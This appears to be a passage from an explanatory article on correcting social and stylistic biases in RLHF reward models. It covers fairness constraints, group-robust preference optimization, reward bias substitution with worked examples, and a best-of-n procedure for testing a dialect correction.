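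Cai and colleagues argue that a neutral reward model would reinforce the generator's original skew. Under the tilt formula, it would only preserve the skew, but that is still a reason to use a reward model biased the other way if the goal is balance. However, this counter-bias is itself an offset, so its effect keeps growing with optimization pressure. If a second round of tuning moved the log-odds by the same amount again, men would fall to 28% of the videos. The researchers suggest searching for a mixture of the two datasets that gives balanced outputs, but the right mixture would depend on how hard the developer optimizes.

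### What fairness constraints equalize

A developer can also add a fairness condition to the reward model's training objective. These conditions equalize different things, and many do not remove an offset between the scores of competing responses. Parity in average reward, as Song and colleagues define it, is an extreme case, because adding a suitable constant to all scores for each group's prompts would satisfy it without changing any output. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) treats rewards as a resource to be distributed, and either adds a measure of how evenly they are distributed to the usual training objective or multiplies the objective by that measure. The measure depends only on the rewards, so it does not single out any social group.

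*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* comes closer to equalizing reliability. It adds a penalty to the usual loss and raises the penalty's weight as long as the groups remain unequal. The paper tests three conditions:

- *Demographic parity*: the reward model gives the response that people preferred the same average probability of winning in every group.
- *Equalized odds*: this holds separately for the pairs that the model ranks correctly and for those it ranks incorrectly.
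- *Counterfactual fairness*: this holds among people who share another attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

In each case, the group is a property of the whole comparison, so the conditions don't prevent the model from scoring one of the two responses lower because of its dialect.

The researchers tested three small models on questions about people where the context doesn't settle the answer, so choosing a stereotyped answer reveals bias. With the best condition for each model, the bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8, from 11.9 to 9.0 and from 11.4 to 8.0. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. But the researchers compared these results with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without a fairness condition, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the condition.

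The paper also states a theorem that a fairer reward model yields an optimized model at least as fair, apart from a small error. Its proof sketch assumes that a reward with a smaller fairness violation cannot produce a larger one after optimization, which is not true in general. Suppose every prompt has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. An ordinary reward model scores the better response higher by 1.1 for group A and 0.85 for group B, so it predicts that response with probability 75% for A and 70% for B. A "fair" model keeps the margin of 1.1 for group A, but for group B it has a huge margin on half of the prompts and none on the rest, so its average probability is 75% for both groups. After optimization at β = 4, the ordinary model leads to the better response 99% of the time for group A and 97% for group B, while the "fair" model leads to it 99% of the time for group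 A and 75% for group B.

A second guarantee is that a KL divergence of K nats can worsen the violation by at most √(2K). A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative above 0.5 nats. Best-of-4 sampling already exceeds that, at 0.64 nats.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, try to improve the fit for whichever group the model currently serves worst. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, is also used for the unrelated group relative policy optimization.) They add the annotator's group to the prompt and minimize the largest group loss instead of the average. During training, each group's weight grows exponentially with its accumulated loss, so updates concentrate on the groups with the highest losses. On survey data about global opinions, the method improved results for the worst-served groups and reduced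 the differences between groups.

This approach addresses the benefit gap between users. Because the model is given the group, it can learn that two groups want different answers. But a high loss doesn't always mean that a model has more to learn. If one group's judges pick the better of two responses 80% of the time and another's 65% of the time, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.50 on the first group and 0.65 on the second. Training would keep shifting weight to the group with noisier judges without helping that group. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance, and they examine a compromise between the two.

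### When the pressure moves to another feature

A correction that works on the test data can still fail once optimization begins. Lamparth and colleagues call one such failure *reward bias substitution*, in which removing one bias from the reward increases the optimization pressure on a correlated feature.

The simplest case has normally distributed features and a score that is a weighted sum of them. An exponential tilt then moves the average of any feature by β times its covariance with the score, measured on the starting model's responses. Suppose the reward model gives a bonus of c for each unit of length, and a developer subtracts it. The average of another feature, such as confidence, changes by

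−β × c × Cov(length, confidence)

If the starting model's shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, and removing the length bonus makes the outputs more confident. Reward benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, the audit distribution, where this covariance may be quite different.

Lamparth and colleagues use this dependence to prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution alone can tell a successful correction from a failed one. They hold the reward model, the correction, the true quality and the audit data fixed, and change only the starting model. None of the inputs to the audit change, so every audit score stays the same, even one that uses the true quality of each response. Yet they construct four starting models that lead to four different outcomes after optimization:

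| | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

The proof assumes that the audit data is separate from the starting model. If the audit uses enough responses from the model that the developer will optimize, it contains the covariances that matter. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the four outcomes become distinguishable if the developer measures true quality and the other biases on outputs optimized with and without the correction. Even then, the result covers only the biases that the developer measured.

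In the reinforcement learning run on a 3-billion-parameter model described earlier, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. The 8-point penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the change.

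The researchers also ran a multiple-choice test, which showed no change, so a developer who relied on it would have called the correction a success. The mechanism is less certain than the result. Penalizing length may discourage hedging, which would explain the rise in confidence, but shorter answers may also be less accurate because they leave out useful reasoning.

Two published corrections for length bias were no more reliable. Lamparth and colleagues applied one of them to five reward models. When they pooled responses to all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection happens among responses to the same prompt, and there the four strongest reward models now favored shorter responses. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their length preference before the correction, whichever direction that had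 been. On a set of math problems, the correlation was positive for all five models, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one.

They also surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. Five show true quality falling in at least one setting, including two where it fell only in the new tests. Another 12 report better quality on optimized outputs but don't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 don't measure the change in quality on optimized outputs. The published evidence therefore can't rule out that most corrections fail, but it doesn't establish that they do. The survey mostly covers length and style, but the remedies for social bias have similar gaps. Kumar and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested their reward models on fixed sets of responses, though Cai and colleagues examined generated videos.

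### A hypothetical dialect correction

Suppose a reward model deducts points for a dialect's grammar and separately adds 0.4 standard deviations for certain formal words. A developer removes the grammar deduction and tests the model on translated pairs whose two versions contain the same formal words. The score gap is zero, so the correction appears to have worked.

In the starting model's own responses, however, the formal words appear in 70% of standard English answers and 30% of dialect ones. If the two varieties are otherwise equal and each initially supplies half of the responses, training at β = 4 still reduces the dialect's share to 37%. Among the dialect responses that remain, the share with formal words rises from 30% to 68%, so a count based on grammar would overstate how much of the dialect survives as its speakers write it. Topic could have the same effect if the reward model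 favors business subjects and the starting model uses the dialect mainly for casual ones.

A bonus for dialect could also go wrong if the detector relies on a few typical words, because training may then teach the model to insert "wanna" into otherwise standard English. The measured share of dialect would recover, but the answers would caricature the dialect. None of the experiments described here has tested these possibilities for a dialect.

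### Testing the optimized outputs

Best-of-n offers a cheap way to check a correction before training a model against it. A test for a dialect offset could go as follows:

1. *Collect responses.* Draw at least 128 responses to each of several hundred prompts from the model that the developer plans to optimize. Repeat this with a model from a different family, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, because the outcome depends on the starting model. If one dialect is too rare to study, ask the model for answers in both.
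2. *Measure gaps and spreads within prompts.* Subtract each prompt's average score, then compare the dialects' averages and standard deviations, before and after the correction. With normal scores, about 300 responses per dialect are enough to detect a 17% difference in spread, but a 5% difference takes more than 3,000. Record the overall scale of the scores too, since a correction that changes it also changes the pressure in reinforcement learning.
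3. *Select at several values of n.* Use the original and corrected scores to find the winners at n = 1, 4, 16 and 100. This takes no new responses. If a prompt has N responses, the one with the i-th lowest score wins a random draw of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
4. *Compare the winners.* Report the change in each dialect's odds, next to the change that selection by human quality ratings would produce. To calculate the benefit gap, have users from each group rate the winners and some randomly chosen responses to their own prompts.
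5. *Look for substitutes.* Track length, confidence and sycophancy, along with features that tend to accompany the dialect, such as formal vocabulary and topic. Measure them within each dialect as well as overall.

The quality control in the fourth step is the expensive part because people have to rate every response to a prompt, not only the winners, so it may have to use a smaller set of prompts. Results at n = 100 cover less than 4 nats of KL divergence, so a developer who uses reinforcement learning should repeat the last two steps on outputs sampled at several points during training.
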